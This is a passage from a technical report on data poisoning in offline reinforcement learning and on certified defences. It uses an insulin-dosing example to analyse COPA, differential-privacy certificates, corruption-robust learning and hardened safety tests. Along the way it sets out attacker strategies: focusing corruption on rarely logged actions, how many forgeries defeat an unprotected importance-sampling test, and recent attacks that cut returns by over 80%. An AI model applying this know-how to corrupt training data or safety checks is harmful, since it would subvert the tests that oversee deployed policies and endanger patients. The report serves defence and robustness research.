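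For example, if J = 0.8, b = 1, ε_DP = 0.5 and δ_DP is negligible, the bound is 0.8 × 0.607, or about 0.49. The attacker could reduce the expected reward by at most 39%. Doubling ε_DP to 1 lowers the bound to 0.29 (own calculations).

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, had already used this argument for other kinds of machine learning. They state the privacy level ε per record, so the guaranteed value shrinks exponentially with the number of changed records k, by a factor of e^(−kε). To halve a non-negative quantity, an attacker has to change at least ln 2/ε records, which is two records when ε is 0.5 and 70 when ε is 0.01.

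The expected reward in the bound is an average over the training noise as well as over episodes. A user who trains and deploys a single policy could therefore get one whose average reward over episodes is below 0.49.

### How Liu and colleagues measured the clean reward

The formula needs a value for J, which can't be read directly from logged data. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random noise and had each play the game ten times. From these 500 plays they calculated a lower bound on J that should hold with 99.9% confidence.

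The statistical margin for 500 independent plays is about 0.087 times b. If the average score in the example were 0.8, the lower bound on J would be 0.713 and the certified reward would drop from 0.49 to 0.43. But ten plays by one policy are not independent samples of the training noise. If each policy scored the same in all ten plays, the effective sample size would be 50 and the margin would be 0.28 times b (own calculations). The published equation adds the margin where it should subtract it, probably because of a misprint.

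The experiments used Freeway, Breakout and Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions. Each log had 2 million transitions, which are single steps with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The table shows the average reward on clean data at noise levels of 1, 2 and 3 (1, 1.5 and 2 for Breakout). C51 and IQL are alternatives to DQN.

| Environment and algorithm | No noise | Low | Medium | High |
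|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 |
| Half Cheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

At the highest noise level, the loss ranged from 14% for Half Cheetah to 74% for C51 in Breakout (own calculation). This loss occurs even if nobody attacks.

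In Half Cheetah at medium noise, the certified reward was 48.8 with 10% of trajectories corrupted and 23.2 with 20%. Liu and colleagues also tested two actual attacks. Replacing the rewards in the corrupted trajectories with random numbers left an average score of 79.7 at 10% corruption and 75.9 at 20%. Reversing the signs of the rewards left 68.5 and 61.0. All these scores are well above the certified values, but both attacks were simple, and a better attacker might bring the score closer to the bound.

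Liu and colleagues can also certify single actions. They measure the share of the 50 policies that choose each action, then use the privacy inequality to bound how far poisoning could change those shares. To compare their method with COPA, they chose noise levels at which both had similar clean rewards. With DQN, the largest number of corrupted trajectories that any action was certified to withstand was 66 for their method and 13 for COPA in Freeway, and 99 and 25 in Breakout. The averages were 58.7 and 10.1 in Freeway, but only 7.6 and 6.6 in Breakout.

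COPA's maximum of 25 in Breakout is the highest possible with 50 groups. The newer method's advantage also depends on Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks privacy loss more precisely over many training steps. With the standard definition, the Freeway average drops from 58.7 to 0.7.

### Is 7.17% against 0.008% a fair comparison?

Liu and colleagues' best-known result is that an attacker could corrupt 7.17% of the trajectories in Freeway without reducing the certified reward by more than half. The figure they give for COPA is 0.008%. Their conference slides repeat the comparison, with 7.17% rounded to 7%, but don't give the size of either log.

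Their own Freeway log has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The figure makes sense only for the log in the COPA paper, which has 121,892 trajectories. Converting the percentages for both games into numbers of trajectories gives a much smaller difference (own calculations):

| Game | Method | Trajectories in log | Share corrupted | Number corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
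| Freeway | Liu and colleagues | 976 | 7.17% | 70 |
| Freeway | COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | 10 |
| Breakout | Liu and colleagues | 3,648 | 2.05% | 75 |
| Breakout | COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | 16 |

In Freeway, the percentages differ by a factor of almost 900, but the numbers of trajectories differ by a factor of seven, and the rest of the gap comes from the size of the logs. COPA's limit depends on the number of groups, so if that number is fixed, the same limit is a smaller percentage of a longer log. Ten trajectories would be about 1% of the smaller log, but COPA might not withstand that many there, because each of its 50 policies would have only about 20 trajectories to learn from.

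The rewards are not comparable either. COPA's bound covers one run of 400 steps, in which the clean policy scores 4 points. Liu and colleagues bound the average reward over full games of about 2,000 steps. Their 50% is also relative to clean training with the same noise. At the highest noise level in Freeway, half the clean reward is 8.0, or about 40% of the 20.1 that DQN achieved without noise (own calculation). The newer method's reward certificates are stronger and more widely applicable, but they are not 900 times stronger.

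### What counts as one corruption?

COPA counts the trajectories that are in one log but not the other, so replacing a trajectory counts as two changes. A replacement can affect two groups, because the new trajectory may enter a different group from the one the old trajectory left. Liu and colleagues count a replacement as one change. They offer a separate certificate against attackers who alter single transitions after data collection.

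| Certificate | Adding a trajectory | Replacing a trajectory | Altering one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues, by trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, by transition | one per transition added | one per transition changed | 1 |

COPA's Freeway result of ten trajectories therefore covers ten additions but only five replacements, while Liu and colleagues' result of 70 covers either 70 additions or 70 replacements. Against an attacker who replaces records, Liu and colleagues' result covers fourteen times as many changes.

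The transition-level certificate tolerates about ten times as many changes as the trajectory-level one. In Freeway, that is about 700 transitions compared with 70 trajectories, but each trajectory has about 2,050 transitions, so 70 trajectories contain about 143,000 (own calculation). Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who edits a finished log can pick the most important transitions. In the insulin example with one dose a day, each trajectory is a single transition, so the two counts are the same.

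Ozisik and Thomas's attacker only adds trajectories, which makes COPA's count the same as theirs.

### When the only log is the suspect one

Both certificates start from a clean log and cover every poisoned log within the budget. A user who suspects poisoning has only one log and doesn't know which records are genuine.

This does not matter for votes on actions, because Levine and Feizi's guarantee depends only on how many records two data sets differ by, and that number is the same whichever one was poisoned. Suppose a user trains 50 policies on a suspect log and their votes split 30, 15 and 5. If the attacker added or removed at most seven trajectories, the clean log is within seven changes of the suspect one, so a vote of policies trained on the clean log would also have picked the small dose.

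The privacy inequality also holds in both directions, but the user learns less from it here. Suppose the policies trained on the suspect log have an average reward of 0.6 in a trustworthy environment. With ε_DP = 0.5 and negligible δ_DP, training on clean data would have given an average reward between 0.36 and 0.99 (own calculation). The user can see from this range how much reward the attack may have removed, but the certificate adds nothing to their direct measurement of the policies they have.

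A reward certificate is more useful before an attack than after one. For example, a hospital with a log it trusts could use the certificate to decide how much noise to add in case someone corrupts a later copy.

### Certificates since mid-2025

No newer certified defence against poisoning in offline reinforcement learning appears to have been published, but attacks have continued to improve. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier attacks were inefficient because they applied rigid limits to each record separately, and reports that current algorithms are fragile when an attacker allocates the changes better.

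*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides the closest new certificate, which is for language models. It extends partition voting to human preference data, the kind of data from which HC-RLHF's cost model learns. The experiments split the data into 20 parts and used DPO to train models of one to four billion parameters. With one poisoned record, the basic method could guarantee harmless output for the first 20 to 26 tokens (word fragments). The certificate applies to the text that a group of models produces by voting, so it does not cover a safety test that relies on a poisoned cost model.

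Other recent work certifies ordinary training without splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes limits on how much poisoning can affect a trained model. These limits are always valid but can be too loose, so the method may fail to certify a robust model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this weakness by solving an exact optimisation problem. Both papers concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

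Work on privacy-based certificates has also continued outside reinforcement learning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies them to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses the same threat with a broader family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

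*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also certifies a minimum reward, but against an attacker who distorts what a trained policy observes rather than the data it learned from.

### Why these certificates do not replace the safety test

COPA and the noise-based method compare poisoned training with clean training, not with the policy in use. Clean training can produce a harmful policy, as it often did with small logs in Thomas and colleagues' insulin simulation. If all 50 of COPA's policies learned the same harmful dose from a short, unpoisoned log, the vote would be unanimous and COPA would give its strongest possible certificate.

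A reward certificate could rule this out if its lower bound were above J(πb). In the insulin example, where J(πb) is 0.4 and with ε_DP = 0.5, training on clean data would have to produce a policy with an expected reward of at least 0.66 for the lower bound to reach 0.4. The good candidate has an expected reward of 0.6, so its lower bound would be only 0.36 (own calculations).

Even then, someone has to measure the clean reward, which Liu and colleagues did with 500 plays. COPA's search also has to try many alternative sequences of actions from the same starting point. Both are easy in a video game. With a patient, the measurement would mean 500 days on untested policies, which the safety test exists to avoid, and the search would be impossible because nobody can return a patient to yesterday's condition to try a different dose.

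A user who could safely run a new policy for 500 days would not need an off-policy test. With returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the Chernoff-Hoeffding margin for 500 days of direct measurement is 0.055, about a third of the 0.158 that the test subtracts after 1,500 logged days (own calculation). The user could run the trials in a trustworthy simulator instead of on the patient, but could then compare the two policies there directly. Estimating the clean reward from the log by importance sampling would avoid the trials but bring back the weakness that Ozisik and Thomas exploited.

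COPA's action certificates depend only on the votes, so they don't need any trials. A user could therefore combine COPA with the safety test by using voting to learn the candidate from the first part of the log, then testing it on the second. But this protects only the search for candidates, which doesn't affect the limit δ. An attacker who corrupts the second part can still get a bad candidate approved, even if the vote that produced it was stable. To protect the approval decision, the user would have to apply voting or privacy noise to the test.

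## What does corruption-robust learning promise, and where are its limits?

Corruption-robust learning tries to learn a good policy from a log that is partly false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, were to their knowledge the first to study this problem for offline data. They proved that some shortfall from the best possible policy is unavoidable, and that it grows with the number of parameters the learner has to estimate.

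### What the attacker may change

The attacker inspects all N transitions in the log and replaces up to εN of them with anything. This attacker is stronger than Peter Huber's classical contamination model allows. As *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) explains, Huber's data come from a mixture in which a share ε is drawn from an unknown contaminating distribution, so nobody chooses which records to corrupt.

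Zhang and colleagues assume that the environment is a linear Markov decision process (linear MDP). In any Markov decision process, the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. In a linear one, d known numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair, and d is the dimension of the problem. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, with weights the learner doesn't know.

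The simplest linear MDP is a table in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs. The insulin example has one decision a day and two possible doses, so it is a table with d = 2 if we ignore differences between mornings.

Data coverage measures how much we can learn from the log about every part of the problem. In the tabular case, coverage, written ξ, is the rarest state-action pair's share of the log. The larger insulin dose makes up a tenth of the log, so ξ = 0.1. With d pairs, ξ can't exceed 1/d. In general, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix.

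### The error that no learner can avoid

Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with an expected reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Zhang and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a policy closer to the best one than an amount of order

d · H · ε

In the proof, the attacker corrupts only records of the rarest action. There are at most N/d of these, and the attacker can rewrite εN of them. The corrupted share of that action's records is therefore dε, not ε. If every reward is 0 or 1, the attacker can raise the action's average reward by dε.

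Suppose this action's average in the log is dε/2 higher than that of its best alternative. If the log is clean, the action really is better by dε/2. If the attacker raised its average by dε, it is worse by dε/2. The records are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart. It loses dε/2 if it picks the action and the log is poisoned, or if it avoids the action and the log is clean. In the full proof, the same choice affects the reward again in most of the H steps, which brings in the factor H.

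For example, suppose 20 doses appear equally often in a log and the attacker controls 1% of the records. The attacker can then rewrite 20% of the records for one dose and raise its average by 0.2, so the learner may lose 0.1 at every step. With 100 doses, the attacker can rewrite every record of the chosen dose (own calculations). Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in general once d reaches 1/ε.

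The bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the attacker knows the probabilities that generated the log but not the log itself. It also holds if the learner decides how to collect the data, because some action is always the rarest. The rare action may by chance appear too often for the attacker's budget, so the proof guarantees only that the attack works in at least a quarter of cases.

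Robust methods for estimating an average or fitting a regression can avoid this growth with dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of tasks, since the learner has to estimate d separate rewards from one shared log and the attacker can concentrate on one of them.

A learner that can still experiment may be better off. For this case, *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) gives a lower bound of ε/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor, that does not depend on d. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.5 out of a possible total reward of 100 (own calculation). In 2021, no known algorithm reached this bound without extra help.

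### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm adapts least-squares value iteration, a standard method that plans backwards from the end of an episode.

1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. Starting with the last step, fit a linear formula that predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Use a regression method that tolerates a share ε of false records.
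3. Where the log contains little information, subtract a penalty from the prediction.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest remaining prediction, then move back one step.

With full coverage, meaning that ξ is above zero, the penalty is unnecessary. The distance from the best policy then has two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The other comes from corruption and is at most a constant times

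(σ + H) · H² · ε / ξ

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Since ξ is at most 1/d, this term is of order H³dε at best. It matches the lower bound in d and ε but has two extra factors of H.

The corruption term does not contain N, so more data do not reduce it. The attacker's budget is a share of the log and grows with it. If ε = 1% in the insulin log and each return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, chance moves the average return on larger-dose days by about 0.04 with 1,500 days of data, 0.013 with 15,000 and 0.004 with 150,000, while the attacker can move it by 0.1 at all three sizes (own calculations). As with Panacea, more data help against the attacker only if the number of false records is fixed.

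Real logs rarely cover everything. In that case, Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy with any policy that the log covers reasonably well. They measure this with a number κ. In a table, κ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the log. The corruption term becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

((σ + H) · H + H²√d) · √(dκε)

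The error now grows with √ε, which is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suspect a better penalty could improve this, since in their simulations neither their penalty nor an earlier one was tight.

In the tabular setting, the main part of their penalty is H·√(ε/share), where "share" is the fraction of the log taken up by a given state-action pair. For the insulin patient whom the larger dose harms, returns average 0.175 on larger-dose days and 0.425 on the others. An attacker with a budget of ε = 5% turns 75 of the 150 larger-dose days into perfect ones, raising their average to 0.59. A learner without a penalty would then switch to the harmful dose. A learner that subtracts the penalties, 0.71 for the larger dose and 0.24 for the smaller one, keeps the smaller dose.

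The penalty also makes real improvements harder to find. For the patient who benefits from the larger dose (0.85 against 0.35), the penalised scores on a clean log are 0.14 for the larger dose and 0.11 for the smaller, so the learner only just picks the better dose. If the user sets ε to 10%, the learner picks the worse one (own calculations, with the penalty's constant set to 1).

### When nobody knows how much is corrupted

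The penalty depends on ε, so the user has to supply ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can avoid this requirement.

Their proof uses a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single decision between two actions, A and B. Let ε = 0.1, and let A make up a share p = 0.1 of the log. In a log of 1,000 records, 100 concern A and all of them are successes. The other 900 concern B, and half of those are successes. Two different situations produce this log:

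- The log is clean. A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time.
- The log is poisoned. A never succeeds, and the attacker has turned all 100 failures into successes.

A learner that approaches the best policy on every clean log has to choose A, which loses 0.5 compared with B if the log is poisoned. Choosing B avoids this loss but loses 0.5 if the log is clean. The same would be true with a million records in the same proportions.

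The possible loss depends on how rare the action is. The table keeps ε at 0.1 and B's success rate at 0.5 (own calculations from the paper's formula):

| A's share of the log | A's average in the log | A's true average if poisoned | Loss from choosing A if poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Knowing that ε may be as high as 0.1 justifies caution, but the learner still can't tell whether the log is poisoned. A cautious learner picks B and loses 0.5 if the log is clean. Zhang and colleagues' bound allows this loss because A is poorly covered (κ = 10), while B is well covered (κ = 1.1).

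With full coverage, robust value iteration doesn't need ε or ξ as an input, provided its regression method doesn't either. If the learner can experiment, another remedy is to try A a few more times.

Recent algorithms for other settings also require the corruption rate, ε. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) both use trimmed means, averages that limit the influence of extreme values, and use ε to set the amount of trimming.

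### Neural networks and irrelevant features

Few real problems are linear in features that are known in advance. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended the theory to broader classes of prediction formulas, which can include neural networks. They measure corruption by the total amount, ζ, that the attacker shifts the reward and the value of the next state over the whole log, rather than by the number of false records, so a small change uses less of the attacker's budget than a large one. Their attacker acts while the data are being collected, so one false state can change the rest of the episode.

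Ye and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to records from parts of the problem where the log has little data, since a false record does the most damage there. Each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they stop changing. In a linear MDP with n well-explored episodes, the corruption term is of order dζ/n, and Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. This term is linear in the amount of corruption. Zhang and colleagues' earlier result for well-explored data was also linear, but their result without full coverage grows with the square root of the corruption.

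The weights have no effect in the insulin example because all records of one dose get the same weight, which leaves that dose's average unchanged (own inference). Weighting can help only when records from different situations share the same parameters.

The theory also requires the user to know ζ. Ye and colleagues suggest a default setting that works without it as long as ζ grows no faster than √n. That limit becomes a smaller fraction of the log as the log grows. They list a fully robust method for an unknown ζ as an open problem.

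*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies learners that first estimate a model of the environment. The unavoidable error again depends on data coverage, and the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H.

Tran and colleagues address problems with more features than records, where a bound that grows with the number of features, d, is useless. They assume that only s unknown features matter and that the attacker corrupts a share ε of whole trajectories. If the log covers the best policy, their corruption term is of order H³√(κsε), with s in place of d. For 10,000 features of which ten matter, replacing √d with √s makes the term about 32 times smaller (own calculation). This doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose proof relies on a problem in which every feature could matter.

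Value iteration is a poor fit for sparse problems. It needs a large enough penalty for every state and action separately, and because the relevant features are unknown, each penalty has to allow for the worst possible selection of them. Together, these penalties make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, in which one part proposes a policy and the other estimates its value. Because the policy is fixed before the estimate is made, only the estimate of that policy's overall value has to be conservative.

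The best version of the result uses a regression method that is too slow for large problems. With a faster method, the error grows with the fourth root of ε, which is about 0.32 when ε is 1%. Even then, one step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution.

### Why these bounds are not certificates

A user must be able to compute a certificate, but the bound for full coverage contains an unknown constant. In the insulin example, with H = 1, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, returns between 0 and 1 have a σ of at most 0.5, so the corruption term is at most 0.15 times that constant. If the constant is 1, the learned policy is within 0.15 of the best one, apart from sampling error. If it is 7, the limit is above 1, which every policy meets because returns lie between 0 and 1 (own calculations). Theorists leave such constants unspecified because they want to know how the error grows rather than how large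 it is for one patient.

The assumptions are hard to check as well. When the states and actions fit in a table, a user can estimate coverage, because corrupting 1% of the log changes each entry's share of the data by at most one percentage point. But a user can't confirm from a partly false log that the environment is linear in the chosen features. The regression methods also need further conditions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) compares two such methods. One works with weak coverage but assumes that the attacker leaves the states and actions alone, while the other tolerates false states and actions but needs stronger coverage.

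The bound also compares the learned policy with the best policy rather than with the one in use. Suppose the learned policy's value is certain to be within 0.15 of the best policy's, and the policy in use is worth 0.4. If the best policy is worth 0.6, the learned one is worth at least 0.45 and is an improvement. If the best is worth 0.42, the learned one may be worth only 0.27. The user doesn't know the value of the best policy, so they can't tell from the bound whether to switch.

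Zhang and colleagues' result that doesn't require full coverage comes closer to what a user needs, because the comparison policy can be the policy in use. That policy produced the log, so κ is 1. In the insulin example with ε = 1%, the corruption term is 0.41 even if every hidden factor is 1. A policy worth 0.4 can't lose more than 0.4 anyway, so this guarantee adds nothing. With ε = 0.1%, the term falls to 0.13 (own calculations), but the guarantee still only limits how much worse the new policy can be than the one in use.

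### Practical methods and stronger attacks

Other methods aim for good results in experiments but don't guarantee a return. Ye and colleagues used their own theory to build one that trains ten neural networks and gives less weight to records on which the networks' predictions differ. They tested it on three simulated robots, with random and adversarial changes to rewards or to the robots' movements. The average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights.

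The results behind the average vary widely. On HalfCheetah, the weighted method scored 7,300 after random changes to the rewards but 1,017 after adversarial ones. With random changes to the movements, it averaged 1,425 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1,660.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proposes changing training to favour solutions whose error stays low when the network's parameters change slightly. The hypothesis is that corrupted data create narrow, unreliable solutions. The paper reports consistent gains for IQL, an algorithm that tolerates some corruption well, and for its robust variant RIQL. Without this change in training, both lose a lot of performance when the attacker alters the observed states or several parts of the data at once.

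Another approach uses a small set of vetted trajectories. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish them from trajectories in the suspect log. The more a suspect trajectory resembles the vetted ones, the more weight it gets, up to a cap of 2. A policy then learns to imitate the weighted log. In tests on four simulated robots, this method kept over 80% of the performance achieved with clean data when up to 60% of the trajectories were corrupted.

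Pandian and Baheri prove a bound on how well the policy imitates the clean data, not on the return it gets. The bound is independent of the corruption rate only if the cap is high enough, and a cap of 2 suffices for rates up to 50%. The bound also includes nine times the classifier's average error, so an average error of 0.05 could add almost half of the largest possible loss to the bound (own calculations).

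The attacks in these tests were also easy to resist. Pandian and Baheri chose the corruptions in advance, and most were random noise, shuffled states or inverted rewards. Imitation ignores rewards, so inverting them can do harm only through the classifier. An attacker who knew about the classifier could write trajectories that resemble the vetted ones, but nobody tested this attack. On HalfCheetah, the method did well even when every trajectory in the log had corrupted actions. The theory can't explain this result, because such a log contains no clean trajectories to favour.

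The approach also has a narrower aim than most offline learning. If the vetted records come from the policy in use, a perfect imitation reproduces that policy without improving on it. In the experiments, the vetted set held a fifth of the expert trajectories, which is not a tiny share.

Attacks on standard algorithms became much more effective in 2025. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) altered 1% of the data, changing values by no more than 5%. Across four algorithms and four tasks, including a driving simulator, this reduced the average return by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker had more knowledge. An established anomaly detector could hardly tell altered records from clean ones.

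In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the most damaging attack setting cut the return on a simulated walking robot by 82% to 85% for the algorithms CQL, BCQ and BEAR, but by only 33% for IQL. IQL had the lowest return on clean data (1,779, against 3,718 for CQL) but the highest after the attack (1,197, against 681 for CQL). Random noise in the same setting cut CQL's return by only 15%.

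These results don't refute the theorems, because neither paper attacked an algorithm with a proven bound. They are also unsurprising given the lower bound. With 1% corruption, the worst case is already a total loss for a problem with 100 features, and neural networks typically use more.

### Does evaluating a fixed policy avoid the dependence on dimension?

Finding the best policy means comparing many actions, which lets the attacker concentrate on one of them. Zhang and colleagues left open whether easier tasks, such as imitating a demonstrator or estimating the value of one fixed policy, avoid the factor d. A safety test estimates the value of one fixed policy.

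For a single decision, their own argument gives a partial answer. Suppose the attacker spends the whole budget on an action that the policy in use picks with probability πb(a) and the candidate with probability πe(a). The action's average reward can move by ε/πb(a), so the candidate's estimated value can move by

ε · πe(a) / πb(a)

This shift is ε times the importance weight. No estimator can distinguish it from a real difference in rewards, so every estimator must be wrong by at least half the shift in one of the two cases (own derivation).

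The attacker's influence depends on the largest weight, not on the number of actions itself. If both policies choose evenly among 100 doses, every weight is 1, and an attacker with 1% of the log can move the estimate by only 0.01. If the policy in use chooses evenly but the candidate always picks one of those doses, that dose has a weight of 100, and the same attacker can move the estimate from 0 to 1. In the insulin example, where the largest weight is 5, the shift is 0.05 (own calculations). Evaluation therefore avoids the dependence on dimension only if the candidate stays close to the policy in use.

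Longer episodes are harder to analyse, and the published results are incomplete. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* studies a setting where the policy being evaluated collects its own data and an attacker can falsify only the rewards. Because the false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the attacker can make temporal-difference learning, the standard method for policy evaluation, produce any answer, no matter how small ε is.

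The paper's remedy uses the median of means. The learner divides the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With 31 groups, 15 false records can spoil at most 15 averages, so the median stays within the range of the clean averages (my example, not the paper's). Choosing the number of groups requires a rough estimate of how many records are false.

With this method, the size of the false rewards no longer matters, but the remaining error still grows with the number of features K, at least in proportion to K^1.5 · √ε. The paper's lower bound also grows with √ε but doesn't depend on K. For ten features, the two differ by a factor of more than 30, ignoring constants (own calculations). So even in this simpler setting, it is unknown how much of the dependence on K is unavoidable.

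*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that off-policy evaluation can work with a very large number of features, d, because the error grows with the logarithm of d when only a few features matter. This result covers sampling error but not corruption. No published work appears to answer Zhang and colleagues' question for off-policy evaluation over several steps when the attacker can change actions as well as rewards.

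## Can the safety test itself be certified?

If a safety test is certified, an attacker who corrupts at most k test records has at most a δ chance of getting a worse policy approved. This holds even if the attacker chooses the corruptions after seeing all the test data, but the candidate policy must not depend on that data.

A safety test can be certified against data poisoning. For example, Ozisik and Thomas's importance-sampling (IS) test becomes certified if the user raises its threshold by α′. It is less clear whether a certified test can still approve good candidates with a realistic amount of data. The constructions below drop records, take a vote across groups of records, or add noise to the verdict. This report assembles them from known statistical tools, and nobody appears to have published any of them for a Seldonian safety test.

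### Dropping the records that help the candidate most

A user who expects at most k forged trajectories can run the IS test in a more cautious way.

1. Fix a cap c before looking at the test data. Clip the weights at c and multiply each by its return, so that every value lies between 0 and c.
2. Drop the k largest values.
3. Compute the Chernoff-Hoeffding lower bound from the remaining values as if they were the whole log, and approve the candidate if the bound is at least J(πb).

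Suppose the attacker has added at most k forgeries to n genuine trajectories, for N records in total. The test keeps the N − k smallest values. At least N − k of the records are genuine, so the average of the kept values can't exceed the average of the N − k smallest genuine values, which can't exceed the average of all the genuine values. The safety margin for N − k values is at least as wide as the margin for n, so the poisoned log's bound never exceeds the clean log's bound. A bad candidate that passes on the poisoned log would therefore have passed on the clean log too, and the probability of passing on the clean log is at most δ.

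In the insulin example, the good candidate has a value of 0.6, the policy in use has a value of 0.4, and the largest weight is 5. On a clean log of 1,500 days, the user can set k to 13 and still approve the good candidate, even if all the dropped values are at the cap. The bound is then 0.403. With k = 14, the bound falls to 0.3998 and the candidate fails (own calculations).

An attacker who replaces records can also delete genuine ones with low values. The test therefore counts each dropped value as zero, the lowest value a deleted record could have had, and still divides by n. The user can then set k to 12.

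Raising the threshold by α′ would allow 12 additions, so dropping records gains little here. Dropping gains more when few genuine values are near the cap, because it lowers the estimate only by what the k largest values add to it, whereas raising the threshold always offsets k records at the cap. If every larger-dose day had a return of exactly 0.85, dropping would allow 16 additions (own calculations).

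Dropping k values at the cap protects the test but lowers the bound by roughly k·c/n. The ordinary safety margin is c·√(ln(1/δ)/2n), so the size of the reduction relative to that margin depends on how k compares with the square root of n. The two are equal when k = √(n·ln(1/δ)/2), which is about 47 for 1,500 days. The same formula gives the approximate number of forgeries that defeats an unprotected IS test when the weights are huge, so protecting against an attack of that size roughly doubles the safety margin (own derivation).

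*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) describes the closest published test to a certified safety test. It checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, or whether two quantities are independent, by comparing a statistic from the data with the values it takes when the records are shuffled. If one record can change the statistic by at most Δ, then r corrupted records can move both the statistic and the shuffled values by up to rΔ, so the test raises its threshold by 2rΔ. A safety test compares its bound with a fixed number, so it needs a margin of only rΔ. Schrab and Kim also found that the higher threshold barely increases the smallest difference the test can detect, as long as r stays below the order of √n, where n is the sample size.

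Their experiments show that such a test can be practical. With two samples of 2,000 records, an ordinary test raised a false alarm almost every time once some records were corrupted. The protected version kept false alarms within its 5% limit with r set to 200, 500 or 800, and could still detect a real difference when corruption exceeded r by enough. But the method relies on shuffling, which is valid only if the records are interchangeable when there is no difference to detect. A safety test checks a mean and has nothing to shuffle, so only the idea of raising the threshold applies to it.

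The classical trimmed mean drops the k smallest and k largest values. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* proves that its error under adversarial corruption is the best possible up to a constant. A safety test should drop only the largest values, because removing low values can push the estimate above the true mean. The published error bound also contains an unspecified constant, which the one-sided argument above doesn't need.

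None of this depends on whether the attacker has seen the data, though that matters a great deal in other testing problems. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) found sharp differences between attackers who see the data first and attackers who don't. For choosing between two fully specified distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that a test built to withstand blind contamination of a share 2ε of the records also withstands contamination of a share ε by an attacker who sees everything. Its proof relies on a limit to how much any one record can change the total score, which the cap provides here.

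### A version for weighted importance sampling

Equivalently, the test with dropped records approves a candidate only if the candidate would pass on every log left after removing up to k records. If the attacker has only added records, and at most k of them, the clean log is one of those logs. This reasoning applies to any safety test, including one based on weighted importance sampling (WIS), for which Panacea's clipping gave no useful protection.

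With WIS, checking every possible removal takes only one sort. Let λ be J(πb) plus the safety margin for N − k records. The WIS estimate is at least λ exactly when

Σ wᵢ · (g(Hᵢ) − λ) ≥ 0

The most damaging records to remove are therefore those with the largest wᵢ·(g(Hᵢ) − λ). If the sum is still at least zero without the k largest positive terms, removing up to k records cannot bring the estimate below λ.

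On the 1,500-day insulin log, the good candidate passes the WIS test with k as high as 88, even if all the removed days had perfect returns. If the attacker can replace records, the test must also allow for k deleted days with a weight of 5 and a return of 0, which lowers the highest k to 50. The corresponding limits for the IS test are 13 and 12. WIS tolerates a higher k because its safety margin is 0.032, compared with 0.158 for IS (own derivation and calculations).

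This protection inherits WIS's error rate on clean data, which can exceed δ. If both doses succeed on 40% of days and every return is 0 or 1, a candidate barely worse than the policy in use passes the clean test about 7% of the time, not 5% (own calculation, using a normal approximation). Ozisik and Thomas would therefore call the result quasi-secure.

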